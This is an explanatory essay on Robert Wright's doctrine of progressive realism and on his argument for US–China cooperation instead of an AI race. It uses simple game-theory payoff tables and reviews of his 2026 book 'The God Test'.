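# Robert Wright's progressive realism and his case against a US–China AI race

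## What progressive realism says, from 2006 to 2024

Progressive realism is a doctrine of American foreign policy that the journalist and author Robert Wright named in a *New York Times* essay in July 2006. Its premise is that the United States should pursue its national interest. Wright argues that technology has tied that interest so closely to the fortunes of other countries that international law, arms control and military restraint serve it better than unilateral power. Since publishing a 2023 op-ed on artificial intelligence in the *Washington Post*, he has applied the same reasoning to AI and opposed a race between the United States and China to build the most capable systems first.

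Wright, born in 1957, made his name with popular books on evolution and religion. In *Nonzero* (1999) he argued that biological and cultural evolution both favor cooperation on a growing scale. He was a senior fellow at the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, around the time he developed progressive realism, and he now publishes the *Nonzero Newsletter*.

Realism is the school of foreign-policy thought that explains what states do, and advises them on what to do, in terms of power and national interest. No authority stands above states, so each has to protect itself. Realists therefore pay more attention to the balance of power than to a country's beliefs or form of government. Quillette's *Empathy for the Devil* (2024), a critique of Wright, cites the scholar John Mearsheimer's image of great powers as billiard balls that differ only in size. Idealists, by contrast, want a country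 to promote its political values, such as democracy and human rights, abroad. Neoconservatives, who had great influence under President George W. Bush, combined that aim with confidence in American military power, and most of them backed the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The other half of Wright's thinking comes from game theory. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always another's loss. It is non-zero-sum if the players can gain together, as trading partners can, or lose together, as neighbouring countries can when an epidemic crosses the border.

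### The 2006 essay

Wright's first premise, taken from the realists, was that "the purpose of American foreign policy is to serve American interests." In a passage reproduced by the environmental magazine Grist, he added a second premise, that technology was making nations more interdependent, so they would more often gain or lose together and less often gain at each other's expense. He concluded that the United States can gain by accepting limits on its own behaviour "when they constrain other nations as well." His examples were agreements to cut carbon emissions if other nations cut theirs and to refrain from war if they do the same.

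The United States would give up some freedom of action by accepting a limit, and it would gain something in return only if other countries were restrained too. Wright could therefore base the case for international governance on self-interest and still expect humanitarian results.

His second argument was that American intervention let other countries free-ride, meaning they benefited without contributing. Even if the Iraq war had made the whole world safer, which Wright denied, America would have spent its own lives and money on a benefit the rest of the world got free. The slaughter in Darfur threatened American security too, he wrote, because terrorists can shelter in collapsed states, but other countries ought to share the expense of stopping it. At this stage he still supported some interventions. In the excerpt quoted in Opinio Juris' *Wright on Progressive Realism*, he called for multilateral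 bodies, ideally under the United Nations, capable of "decisively forceful intervention and nation building."

Wright broke with traditional realists on two points. He called their indifference to what goes on inside other countries "untenable", and he thought progressive realism's most distinctive feature might be its emphasis on international law and governance, which realists generally expect to matter little when a powerful state's interests are at stake.

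### The growing lethality of hatred

A sympathetic blogger at the *Washington Monthly* was puzzled about how the essay applied to terrorists, who don't sign treaties, and was dismissive of it for that reason. Wright replied with a restatement, which the magazine posted as *Progressive Realism, Take 2*. It is the clearest short account of how he argues from self-interest to global governance.

Progressive realism starts from a trend that Wright called the "growing lethality of hatred". He had described it more fully in *Will Globalization make Hatred More Lethal?*, a short article published in The Wilson Quarterly before the *Times* essay. As biotechnology develops, fermenters, centrifuges and gene sequencers spread through universities and industry. The internet carries recipes for weapons and helps scattered groups coordinate and recruit cheaply. Small groups can therefore kill thousands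 of people, perhaps millions, without any state's army. Fifty years earlier, Wright wrote, the United States could have aimed simply to make every foreign government like or fear it, but governments can no longer block every serious threat to Americans.

In the restatement, Wright argued that Washington should avoid giving people reasons to hate America. It should stay out of wars like the one in Iraq, respect international law, and try to understand how other peoples see things. But even if hatred falls, he argued, American security in half a century will still require "an unprecedented level of intrusive arms control encompassing all nations".

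A rough calculation shows why he needed both. Before the invasion, Wright had suggested in Slate's *Legalizing War Against Iraq* that ten times as many people hating America intensely would mean roughly ten times as many new terrorists. By the same reckoning, if each terrorist can kill ten times as many people, a tenfold fall in the number who hate America intensely would only return the danger to its original level.

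The *Slate* column used "intrusive" to mean short-notice inspections by an international agency in every country, including the United States. The inspections would enforce the existing treaty against biological weapons, which Wright described as toothless. He answered the objection that Americans would be giving up sovereignty by writing that the question "isn't whether to sacrifice sovereignty, but how," since a small group able to slaughter them had already taken some of it away.

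Wright's case for spreading democracy is the part of his argument that sounds least like realism. Inspections work better in open societies, and he held that free-market democracies have a "natural" transparency about such things as biotechnology plants. Their stake in the world economy also gives them a reason to keep order. So American security would be best served if every nation were a free-market democracy by the time the inspections became indispensable. Wright conceded that this sounded neoconservative. He answered that the need would arise only over decades, and that economic liberty strongly encourages political liberty, so the United States should trade with countries like Iran and North Korea rather than invade them. In the restatement, he offered no evidence that economic liberty has this effect, though his case for relying on trade to spread democracy depends heavily on it.

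Wright had worked out most of this by September 2002, when *Slate* ran his nine-part series "A Real War on Terrorism". *Slate presents its "Real War on Terrorism"* (2002), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, listed the propositions as they appeared: smaller and smaller groups will be able to kill larger and larger numbers, rapid technological change will create more groups with grievances, and discontent anywhere is becoming a matter of American national security. Wright wanted officials to judge every policy partly by the hatred it would arouse.

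Within hours, a reader who signed as jaek identified a weakness in the argument. If nineteen hijackers are enough, it hardly matters whether Osama bin Laden has tens of thousands of sympathisers or far fewer, and some extremists will never be appeased. A year later, the blog post *The Long View 2003-09-11* (2003) objected instead that terrorists had grown bolder in the 1990s because America looked ready to retreat. Jaek's point is more damaging to the hope of winning people over, but if anything it strengthens the case for inspections, because goodwill alone cannot remove a danger that a handful of people can create.

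### Is it realism?

The label caught on quickly, and its meaning soon began to broaden. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, used it in *Progressive Realism*, published in the Bangkok Post in August 2006. Nye wanted Washington to use both military force and the power to attract, a combination he called smart power, and to encourage democracy patiently and without coercion. He shared Wright's concern with terrorism, pandemics and climate. But he also listed the rise of a hostile power in Asia among four major threats, whereas Wright's restatement includes no rival great power. Nye proposed to bring China into the international system as a responsible stakeholder while hedging through close ties with Japan and India.

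Others doubted that the idea belonged to realism. The contributor who discussed the essay at Opinio Juris, a blog on international law, liked the broader notion of self-interest but did not expect realists to agree that it led to multilateralism. They might ask why America should hand control to a United Nations that had yet to prove itself on security. The free-rider argument could also support the opposite conclusion. If other countries benefit from American efforts, a realist might advise America to do some free riding of its own. The argument also depends on nations wanting the same outcome and disagreeing only about who should bear the burden, but they disagreed about the goal in Iraq.

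Scott Winship addressed the same problem from the Democratic side in *Progressivism + 'Nonzero'ism = Realism*. He supported the programme in principle and summed it up as "democracy promotion…slowly". He thought the word "progressive" unnecessary, because Wright was offering realism with a different estimate of costs and benefits. Winship wrote that either the two camps define American interests differently or one of them is wrong about how to advance them. This is a fair account of the disagreement, which is largely about the factual question of whether binding rules make a powerful state safer.

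Michael Lind, who like Wright worked at New America, wanted to drop the word "realism". His *The US foreign-policy future* separated two meanings of the term. One is plain pragmatism, which liberal internationalists such as Franklin Roosevelt had practised without relying on realist theory. The other is Realpolitik, the exclusive pursuit of relative power and security, whose leading thinkers distrusted democracy and scoffed at international law. Lind concluded that progressives should be realistic but not realists. His history is selective, but his point applies to Wright, whose respect for law and institutions is standard liberal internationalism. Wright adds a justification from self-interest and a stronger aversion to intervention, which became plain only later.

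### Two kinds of empathy

In December 2016, a month after Donald Trump's election, Wright restated the doctrine in The Nation, this time focusing on a different failing: American foreign policy lacked cognitive empathy. This means understanding how the world looks to another person or government, without necessarily sharing their feelings or approving of them. He wrote that American foreign policy had plenty of emotional empathy, or feeling another person's pain, and that advocates of intervention were good at arousing it.

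In Wright's examples, officials who had considered how Iraq looked to its Sunni minority might have predicted that replacing a Sunni ruler with a Shiite one would frighten Sunnis into revolt. Likewise, officials who had considered how Syria looked to Bashar al-Assad would not have insisted that negotiations begin with his giving up power, since authoritarian leaders rarely do, especially when they may face prosecution in exile.

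Wright then distinguished his position from Henry Kissinger's realism. A progressive realist may tolerate an oppressive government, because overthrowing it can bring carnage, but should not fund or arm it. He argued that respect for international law restrains the United States from blunders like Iraq and encourages other countries to respect the law too. He noted that Russia cited NATO's unauthorised intervention in Kosovo to justify its own move into Georgia in 2008. Climate change, biological weapons and cyberwarfare also give nations a mutual interest in "symmetrical, enforceable restraints". He closed with three rules: do no harm, respect international law, and nurture global governance.

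Critics object on moral grounds to Wright's toleration of abuses by foreign governments. In Quillette's reading, he holds that the persecution of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang and Assad's attacks on civilians are none of America's business. Wright defends his position by its consequences. He argued that without the armed rebellion that the United States and its allies supplied, hundreds of thousands of Syrians would have been alive, though under an oppressive regime. This defence depends on what would have happened otherwise, and it does less to answer critics who want Washington to condemn or sanction abuses without going to war. Lind had already argued that invasion and silence were not the only options.

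### The report cards of 2020

After Joe Biden's election, Wright used progressive realism to grade candidates for the new administration. Nonzero Newsletter's *Introducing the progressive realism report card* graded them on five criteria, which Wright contrasted with the outlook of "the Blob", a mocking name for the bipartisan foreign-policy establishment. He and his colleague Connor Echols began with Antony Blinken, soon to be Biden's choice for secretary of state. A week later, Wright (2020) published the report card of William Burns, a career diplomat and former ambassador to Russia, in *Could William Burns save Biden's foreign policy?* Burns did far better than Blinken.

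| Criterion | Blinken | Burns |
|---|---|---|
| Military restraint | D- | B |
| Cognitive empathy | C+ | A |
| Respect for international law | D+ | B |
| Support for international governance | B | A |
| Universal engagement | D+ | A- |
| Overall | C- | A- |

Blinken's lowest mark was for military restraint. He had been advising Biden, then a senator, when Biden voted to authorise the Iraq war, and he later wrote an op-ed with the neoconservative Robert Kagan that blamed the war's failure on how it was carried out. He had also helped shape the policy of arming rebels in Syria, and he thought the United States had used too little force there.

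Blinken's mark for cognitive empathy was mixed. He accepted that NATO's expansion had made Vladimir Putin feel threatened, and that Russia felt betrayed when the 2011 Libya operation, which the UN had authorised to protect civilians, turned into regime change. But he also called North Korea's Kim Jong-un impulsive and perhaps irrational, which Wright and Echols thought failed to explain how Kim had survived in power. They also objected to his suggestion that Poland and the Baltic states might have been in danger outside NATO. That objection depends on their own view of Putin as fairly cautious, so the grade reflects agreement with Wright as well as skill at understanding other people's perspectives.

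The graders found a double standard in Blinken's approach to international law. He condemned Russia's seizure of Crimea on legal grounds but showed no similar concern about the legality of the Iraq war, the arming of Syrian rebels or the American invasion of Panama. His best grade was for international governance, because of his work on the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal. The graders lowered it somewhat because he proposed keeping other sanctions on Iran even if the United States returned to the deal.

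Universal engagement means keeping diplomatic and economic relations with every kind of government. Blinken rejected cutting the American economy off from China's, and the graders gave him credit for that. They faulted him for describing a contest between "techno-democracies" and "techno-autocracies, like China", and for proposing a league of democracies, which they thought would deepen divisions when environmental and arms-control problems called for broad cooperation. Burns was sceptical of such leagues. He also wanted international rules for AI and genetic engineering, for which Wright gave him credit. Burns feared what unrestrained work in those fields could lead to amid intense rivalry between nations.

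In December Wright set out four principles in the *Washington Post*, and published a longer version in Nonzero Newsletter's *Kicking the Trump habit*. He was answering Michael McFaul, Barack Obama's ambassador to Russia, who had asked where the progressive idealists were. They were everywhere, Wright replied, and about to run foreign policy again. Moon Chung-in, a South Korean scholar and former presidential adviser, summarised the principles in APLN's *The Trap of the Biden Administration and Progressive Idealism*:

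- Strategic humility: well-meant interventions tend to make things worse, as in Libya and Syria.
- Cognitive empathy: the Obama team failed to foresee how sharply Putin would react to the fall of Ukraine's president Viktor Yanukovych.
- No division of the world into good and evil, which Wright saw in Blinken's talk of techno-autocracies.
- Respect for international law and for other states' sovereignty, which rules out regime change without UN consent.

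Moon found the analysis incisive, though he was not persuaded by all of it.

### What changed after 2006

In the 2006 restatement, universal free-market democracy was a condition of long-run American security. None of these lists includes it, and by 2020 Wright was using enthusiasm for spreading democracy to identify his opponents. He kept trade with authoritarian states as a criterion but no longer promised that it would make them free. The change leaves a practical difficulty for the enforceable limits on dangerous technology that he still wanted. He had earlier counted on open societies to make inspection easier, but with a closed state, negotiators have to obtain that openness through the treaty.

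In 2006, Wright presented cognitive empathy, or understanding foreign perspectives, as one of several ways to reduce popular hatred. By 2016 it came first in his argument, and it increasingly meant understanding rulers such as Assad, Putin and Kim, whose reactions Washington needed to predict. Wright also became more wary of force, replacing his support for a UN-backed capacity for intervention and nation building with the principle "do no harm".

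### The dispute with David Lammy

In 2024 David Lammy, then foreign-affairs spokesman of Britain's Labour Party, also adopted the name for his own approach, in a *Foreign Affairs* article titled "The Case for Progressive Realism". He proposed using realist means for progressive ends, such as countering climate change and defending democracy. In a speech published by the Fabian Society, he described this as putting Bevin at the service of Cook. Ernest Bevin, Labour's post-war foreign secretary, helped to found NATO, and Robin Cook, a later Labour foreign secretary, promised a foreign policy with an ethical dimension in the 1990s. In a Groupe d'études géopolitiques interview, *The Lammy Doctrine, A Conversation With The Shadow Foreign Secretary* (2024), Lammy gave the highest priority to European security and deterring Russia.

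This nearly reverses Wright's doctrine, which starts with the national interest as the end and arrives at law and restraint as the means. Lammy starts with progressive ends and uses state power to secure them. The difference showed over Syria, where Lammy regretted that the United States had not enforced its "red line" against chemical weapons in 2013 and argued that the failure had emboldened Putin. Van Jackson, a critic of American primacy, disputed that claim in *The Contradictions of "Progressive Realism," and How to Overcome Them* (Duck of Minerva, 2024). He also denied that "realist means" exist and asked what in Lammy's programme would prevent another Iraq.

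Wright (2024) disowned the British version in *Real Progressive Realism*, written when Labour won the election that July and Lammy was about to become foreign secretary. He called it a variant of "Blobthink", though a "less pernicious" one than some, and said that Lammy was giving a new name to the policy Western centre-left parties had followed for years. Wright's account of the danger had by then moved well beyond terrorism. He wrote that a world split by a new cold war would fail to prevent conflict in outer space, pandemics from poorly regulated biotechnology, and the turmoil that ungoverned AI could bring. He thought AI would be especially hard to manage if countries developed it in a cold-war environment.

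## The argument in theory: why shared danger calls for a US–China agreement on AI

Wright applied progressive realism to AI in a June 2023 *Washington Post* op-ed, *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI*. A slightly different version ran in his newsletter as *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (2023). There he called for a change in foreign policy as large as the one that followed George Kennan's 1947 *Foreign Affairs* article, signed "X", which argued for "containing" the Soviet Union. Wright wanted the new change to be toward engagement with China. He wrote that the United States had a "vital interest" in reversing the slide toward a second cold war and drawing China into an international effort to guide the technology.

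He returned to the subject in *The God Test*, a book for general readers that came out in June 2026 and treats AI as a turning point in the whole history of life. Taken together, the op-ed, the book and the interviews he gave about it contain an argument in five steps:

1. AI creates dangers that cross borders.
2. No state can contain those dangers alone.
3. States therefore need common rules, and the rules need intrusive monitoring.
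4. A cold war makes such monitoring unobtainable.
5. So easing tension with China serves the interests of the United States.

Wright's examples for the first step have improved since 2023. In the op-ed he set aside the most catastrophic scenarios and listed what AI was nearly certain to do, which was to cause waves of unemployment, help partisans stoke tribal conflict, and give better tools to hackers and to "mind hackers" who draw vulnerable people into dark worlds. A country could try to manage much of that by itself. In a Lawfare podcast, Rozenshtein and Wright's *"The God Test" AI as Cosmic Reckoning, with Robert Wright* (2026), he described someone using AI to build a biological weapon and start a pandemic far worse than Covid, and a hacking system that copies itself from one data centre to the next. He thought both were much less likely than job losses, but said that in cases like these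 "national policy alone cannot keep your nation safe."

Two months after the op-ed, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman made a similar case in *Foreign Affairs*. They wrote that because AI spreads so easily, its governance "can have no gaps". They hoped that Washington and Beijing could cooperate on AI while remaining adversaries elsewhere. Wright replied in NonZero Newsletter's *AI enlightenment is dawning* that their reasoning called for a much broader détente. He argued that if the stakes were that high, both governments should give their other disputes lower priority. A system with no gaps would need every other country too, but China comes first because, as Bremmer and Suleyman argued, an uncontrolled race between the two leading powers could end any hope of a wider consensus.

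The fourth step is the weakest, at least in the strong form given above. In the op-ed, Wright wrote that fine-grained monitoring, and rules that negotiators must keep revising, are "much harder to reconcile with a cold war atmosphere". He also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who saw a precedent in the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. But the two countries reached those agreements during a cold war. Wright accepts that a tense relationship leaves room for some deals, though he told Rozenshtein that a few separate agreements would probably not be enough, because AI requires more transparency than nuclear weapons did. The conclusion is therefore a matter of degree. Hostility toward China makes AI safety harder to achieve, and Washington should weigh that when it decides how hard to press its other disputes.

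### From natural to organic transparency

Wright had already made the first three steps in his 2006 argument for arms control, where biotechnology was the main danger. The fourth is new. In 2006 he saw closed societies as the obstacle to inspection, and his remedy was the "natural" transparency of free-market democracies. In 2023 he saw hostility between governments as the obstacle.

In *The God We Deserve*, a 2026 interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Wright described what he called "organic transparency". When Chinese and American businesspeople, scientists and performers have drinks together, each country learns more about what is going on in the other. Wright said that during the Cold War, Americans could be fairly sure that nothing deeply hostile was going on in France or England, partly because the countries were so closely engaged.

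Natural transparency and organic transparency both describe an informal openness that supplements official inspection and that commerce helps to produce. But natural transparency depends on a country's type of government, whereas organic transparency depends on its relationship with another country and so can develop even with a dictatorship. Organic transparency, the newer idea, therefore suits Wright's later view that America should "get out of the business of trying to govern other countries". His examples, France and England, don't quite support it, because both were democracies as well as friends and so cannot show how much contact alone would reveal about an authoritarian state. Scientists who visit often may notice that a laboratory has changed direction, but they are less likely to learn what is running inside a guarded data centre.

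### How much danger is enough?

A small game, which is not Wright's, illustrates what shared danger can and cannot do. The United States and China each choose whether to restrain AI development or race. If both restrain it, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Racing also raises the risk of an accident that would hurt both countries, so each loses *c* for every country that races. In the table, the American score comes first.

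| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 1 − *c*, 4 − *c* |
| US races | 4 − *c*, 1 − *c* | 2 − 2*c*, 2 − 2*c* |

If China restrains, the United States scores 3 by restraining and 4 − *c* by racing, so racing is better if *c* is below 1. If China races, the United States scores 1 − *c* by restraining and 2 − 2*c* by racing, so racing is again better if *c* is below 1. China faces the same choice. Whatever the other does, each country therefore does best to race if *c* is below 1 and to restrain if *c* is above 1.

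When *c* is below 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the best choice for each player leaves both worse off. If *c* = 0.9, two racing countries score 0.2 each when they could have scored 3, yet neither can improve its score by stopping alone. A country that races gains 1 and loses 0.9 from the added risk, while its rival loses 2.9. So even a very large shared danger may not lead self-interested states to restrain themselves. Wright needs the third step, on rules and monitoring, to get from shared danger to restraint.

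A penalty for racing can make restraint the better choice. If inspectors detect racing with probability *p*, and the sanction lowers the offender's score by *s*, racing carries an expected penalty of *p* × *s*. Without the penalty, racing improves a country's score by 1 − *c*, so restraint is better once *p* × *s* exceeds 1 − *c*. When *c* is 0.5, a sanction of 2 is enough if inspectors catch more than one offender in four. If they catch only one in twenty, the sanction has to exceed 10.

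Each government acts on its own estimate of these numbers. If Washington puts *c* at 1.5 and Beijing puts it at 0.5, Washington holds back and Beijing races, so convincing only one government of the danger leaves that government exposed. If both put *c* above 1, both hold back even without inspections. Verification matters most when leaders take the danger seriously but still think a lead is worth the risk, and the more they fear an accident, the less reliable the inspectors have to be. In *The God Test*, Wright tries to persuade people that *c* is high, and his proposals for transparency would raise *p*.

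### The fear of losing

Realists can object that states care about relative gains, so a country may turn down a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits a rival more. Suppose each government cares only about the gap between the two scores. A country that races alone is then ahead by (4 − *c*) − (1 − *c*) = 3. The harm from an accident, *c*, cancels out because both countries suffer it, so the expected penalty must exceed 3 to deter racing. No real government is that indifferent to disaster at home, but one that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, to give its owner permanent dominance may come fairly close.

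Wright replies that the benefits of winning the race are smaller than they look and the dangers of racing are greater. He told Labenz that he saw no evidence that China wants to impose its system of government on the world. He also expects a headlong race to damage the free institutions it is supposed to protect. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today*, he argued that rapid AI progress would cause disorder, which tends to bring authoritarians to power, as it did in Germany between the world wars. AI would then give them excellent tools, he said. Labenz suggested that a lead could provide time for safety work, which he understands to be Anthropic's strategy. Wright answered that anyone who grasps how delicate that moment will be should want to slow down.

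Wright worries most about the last stretch of the race. Both governments have nuclear weapons, and if they believe, rightly or wrongly, that the winner will dominate, the one slightly behind has a strong incentive to wreck the leader's project, perhaps by bombing its data centres. Wright called the idea of an existential race with China a "suicidal ideology" in Lichtenberg's *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI* (2026), a *Fortune* interview.

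This is a good argument against seeking dominance, but it is less reassuring to a government that fears its rival will seek dominance anyway. To answer that fear, Wright relies on his benign reading of Chinese aims, which he asserts more than he defends in these interviews.

### Catching a cheat

An agreement is also worth little if either side can break it without being detected. In a review of *The God Test* for UnHerd, Scialabba (2026) noted that unleashing a catastrophe with AI would not take the sizable industrial complex needed to build a nuclear bomb, and would be much harder to detect. Labenz pointed out that looking inside another country's data centres would require very deep joint monitoring.

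Wright grants all this and sees it as a reason to start improving relations now, since he thinks formal inspection will leave gaps that only organic transparency can fill. Labenz had in mind more specific measures that researchers have proposed: chips that disclose their location, and data centres that report whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. He said the second idea still needs serious technical work.

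The difficulty depends on what the agreement limits. To train one of the most powerful models, a state needs many chips and a large building to house them, which inspectors can hope to find, but a small group needs much less to misuse a finished model. Wright's best examples of danger across borders, the engineered pandemic and the self-copying hacker, involve this kind of misuse. A US–China agreement could reduce these dangers most by controlling which models anyone builds or releases.

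Shapira asked Wright whether he would support a pause in AI development. Wright said he would welcome a temporary halt to large training runs if there were enough transparency to keep Americans from panicking about secret Chinese cheating and demanding pre-emptive strikes. When Shapira suggested that drones might enforce a treaty with airstrikes, Wright answered that this could itself be destabilising. In the terms of the game, he is reluctant to let *s* grow very large, so *p* has to be high, which requires a lot of verification in the field where he thinks verification is hardest.

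### Cheetahs, gazelles and telephones

In Kuo's *But China!*, an interview on the China podcast Sinica, Wright compared the AI race to evolution, with the difference that human rivals can talk to each other. Faster cheetahs leave only the faster gazelles alive to breed, faster gazelles do the same for cheetahs, and neither species can call a halt. Some people regard the AI race as inevitable in the same way.

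Wright doesn't think people can escape competition. He told Labenz that arms races have often been creative in evolution, and that AI will keep advancing under powerful pressures. He objects to the "gratuitous" arms race because it gets in the way of dealing with the technology. He added that slowing down would not mean stopping, because people would keep finding uses for the AI they already had.

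Unlike the cheetah, the two leaders can telephone each other, but how much that helps depends on the payoffs. If *c* is below 1 and nobody can detect cheating, both leaders can promise restraint over the phone and each will still do better by breaking the promise. Talking helps more if each side would hold back once it was sure the other would too, or if the call leads to inspections.

finiteape's *The God Test*, a long and mostly critical review, raised a harder problem. Wright's book cites the Cuban Missile Crisis as a case in which Kennedy and Khrushchev found a way out by understanding each other's position. But nuclear weapons bring their owners little benefit outside a conflict, so two countries without them may be as well off as two countries with them. AI earns money for the companies and states that develop it even in peacetime. In the game, a private profit of 1 from racing would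 double the gain from 1 to 2, so *c* and the expected penalty together would have to exceed 2. Wright's remark that applications would continue during a pause is a partial answer. Companies could still sell what they had, but they would give up the profits from the next model.

### Deterrence instead of trust

Dan Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety researcher, has proposed a way to restrain the race that requires much less goodwill. He set it out in "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. A country that saw its rival approaching a decisive lead could sabotage the rival's AI infrastructure, by cyberattack or by more violent means. The paper argues that if both countries know this, neither will try for such a lead. It calls this arrangement mutually assured AI malfunction, after mutually assured destruction,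 the nuclear stand-off in which an attacker can expect to be destroyed in return. In the game, the rival itself would punish a country for racing ahead.

Wright discussed the paper with Hendrycks on his podcast and published his doubts alongside the recording, as *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*. He thought the comparison with nuclear deterrence failed at a critical point, because the rules are fuzzier and each side's actions can be read in more than one way. He suspected, for instance, that China found American limits on its chip imports far more threatening than officials in Washington realised. Deterrence of this sort works only if each government can tell what the other will take as a threat, and Wright thinks the United States has historically been very bad at that.

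Let *q* be the probability that a rival misreads the signs and attacks a country that is restraining itself. Restraint then makes a country safer only to the extent that *p* is greater than *q*. If *c* is 0.5 and the sanction is 2, a *p* of 0.5 easily deters racing when *q* is zero. But when *q* is 0.3, restraint lowers the expected penalty by only 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 gained by racing, so both countries race.

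Wright still draws on the paper for his warning about attacks on the leader's data centres. This creates some tension, because if sabotage is likely enough to make racing dangerous, it ought to discourage racing. But a threat too vague to guide a government's behaviour can still be serious enough to start a war. Hendrycks's scheme would also need good information about the rival's projects, so it does not remove the need for monitoring.

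### Governance without a world government

Rozenshtein, a law professor, doubted that anyone needed to be persuaded of the value of cooperation. He said even the most hardline China hawks would welcome it if they thought it possible, just as nuclear theorists in the early Cold War would have been glad to see both superpowers give up their bombs. He wanted to know what institutions could sustain cooperation when each side had reason to cheat, and he suspected that the book's answer came close to world government.

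Wright prefers "global governance" to "world government" because the latter suggests centralised power, which he considers especially dangerous once AI is involved. If a single global authority turned totalitarian, no outside rival could check it. He wants arrangements that are as decentralised and democratic as possible, and only as many as the technology requires. The United States and China could make many of these arrangements between themselves. He discussed the case against global AI governance, and the prospects for a worldwide pause, with Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute in a conversation published as *The US-China AI Race* (2026).

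Wright turned from institutions to psychology to explain how to get there. He told Rozenshtein that people judge their own nation by one standard and its adversaries by another, and that deep enough agreements will be out of reach until people get better at seeing how things look from the other side. He has practised mindfulness meditation for this purpose and recommends it, though not as the only way. Seeing the other side's view may be necessary for a lasting agreement, but it leaves Rozenshtein's question mostly open, because two governments that understood each other perfectly would still race if *c* were below 1 and cheating carried no penalty.

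### What reviewers made of the hope

Reviewers of *The God Test* accepted Wright's account of the danger much more readily than his solution. Publishers Weekly's review, *The God Test* (2026), called the book "intriguing but unconvincing" and its solutions "overly simplistic". The finiteape blogger complained that Wright never asks whether any of what he wants could happen. Scialabba agreed that the case for some international governance was a "no-brainer", but added that the case for nuclear disarmament had been a no-brainer for sixty years. Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* (2026) commended the book's faith in humanity but called instead for "a politics of skepticism and resistance".

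Other reviewers were warmer. Kirkus Reviews (2026) called the book a compelling case for bending AI toward human values by changing ourselves. In *The God Test* (2026), a blog review, Bayesian Investor wanted more detail on policy but thought that even small steps toward a global community could improve the chances of agreements to slow AI down. The reviewer noted that external threats often help dissolve tribal fights.

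Wright's hope rests largely on that effect. "Shared trepidation", he writes in the book, "can foster cooperation", and he expects people to get better at cooperating as AI becomes more godlike and more frightening. In the game, this means that *c* rises as AI improves. But the reward for winning may rise as well, and fear of the technology helps Wright's case only if it grows faster than the fear of coming second. If a lone racer stood to score 10 instead of 4, *c* would have to pass 7 before restraint became the better response to a rival's restraint.

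Wright was somewhat encouraged in 2026, when a summit in Beijing led to an agreement to begin talks on AI. By his account, the two governments were mainly concerned with what terrorists or other outsiders might do with a powerful hacking model. He hoped they would go on to discuss whether AI was moving too fast, a harder subject because each government would have to limit itself.

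## Past cases and experiments: does understanding a rival help?

Wright's advice on China rests partly on his account of earlier failures. In *The ultimate Blob blind spot*, Wright (2023) suggested that if one mistake lay behind most of them, a good candidate would be a "cognitive empathy deficit" among the people who run American foreign policy. There is good evidence that governments misread one another, but it is much harder to show that trying to see the other side's view would have prevented the failures. Some experiments suggest that doing so can make people more hostile.

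### Iraq, Syria, Georgia, Ukraine and Iran

Iraq is Wright's best case. American officials assumed that Iraqis would greet their troops as liberators and gave too little thought to how Sunnis would react to losing power. According to Abbe (2026) in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph, the occupation authority also mistook senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party for true believers and purged them, which made a stable transition much harder. Abbe warns that Americans could misjudge Chinese soldiers in the same way, since some may join the Communist Party mainly to get promoted.

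A better understanding of Iraq might have prevented the invasion, or at least the purge. Blinken and Kagan favoured a different explanation, that the Bush administration carried out the war badly. The two explanations overlap, because the purge was a blunder in execution that came from misunderstanding Iraqis.

Wright thinks Washington misread Assad in Syria by expecting him to negotiate his own removal, and that dropping this demand could have allowed serious talks sooner. Lammy instead blamed the use of too little force. Assad, who had Russian and Iranian backing, may also have been unwilling to share power on any terms. In that case, Washington would have learned from understanding him better that no deal was available. He lost power only when rebels took Damascus in December 2024, which fits Wright's remark that such rulers almost never surrender it.

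Wright thinks NATO governments failed to see what precedent they were setting when they bombed Serbia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Security Council's approval. He notes that Russia cited the episode to justify its 2008 move into Georgia, and he wrote in The Nation that it "may have helped provoke" the move. Russia's justification is on record, but Wright is guessing that the episode helped provoke the move. A government that has decided to use force will usually find a precedent, and Russia had its own reasons for wanting to control Georgia, which was trying to join NATO.

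Wright's account of Russia and Ukraine relies on the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which then arms in response. As Current Affairs' *What Everyone Should Know About the 'Security Dilemma'* (2024) explains, even forces meant mainly for defence have some capacity for attack. NATO's members could therefore see its expansion as defensive while Moscow saw a threat. This implies a need for more caution about expanding the alliance and, in 2014, for more preparation for Putin's reaction to the fall of Yanukovych.

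Another explanation is that Putin wanted Ukraine. In July 2021 he published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and a ruler who believes that has a motive to invade regardless of what NATO does. The realists Stephen Walt and John Mearsheimer also explain the 2022 invasion through the security dilemma. Van Rythoven disputes their use of the idea in *What Walt and Mearsheimer Get Wrong About the Security Dilemma*.

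The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is the one case that began as a success. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, with inspections, in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored the sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the limits the next year. In his report card on Blinken, Wright objected to keeping other sanctions in place if America returned to the deal. To Iran's leaders, a deal that brings little relief is hardly worth keeping, and officials who saw this would have protected the economic benefits Iran was promised. Supporters of sanctions can answer that economic pressure got Iran to negotiate. Critics of the deal also complained that its main limits would expire and that it left out missiles and allied militias. The negotiators probably needed both the pressure and a sense of what Iran would accept.

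### Judging in hindsight

Wright chose most of these cases because they went badly, which limits what they can prove. Suppose officials misread the other side in 80 of every 100 major decisions, whether or not the decision turns out well. Anyone who studies only the failures will then find a misreading in 80 per cent of them, even if misreading caused none. A proper test would also include the successes and compare how well officials understood their rivals in each group.

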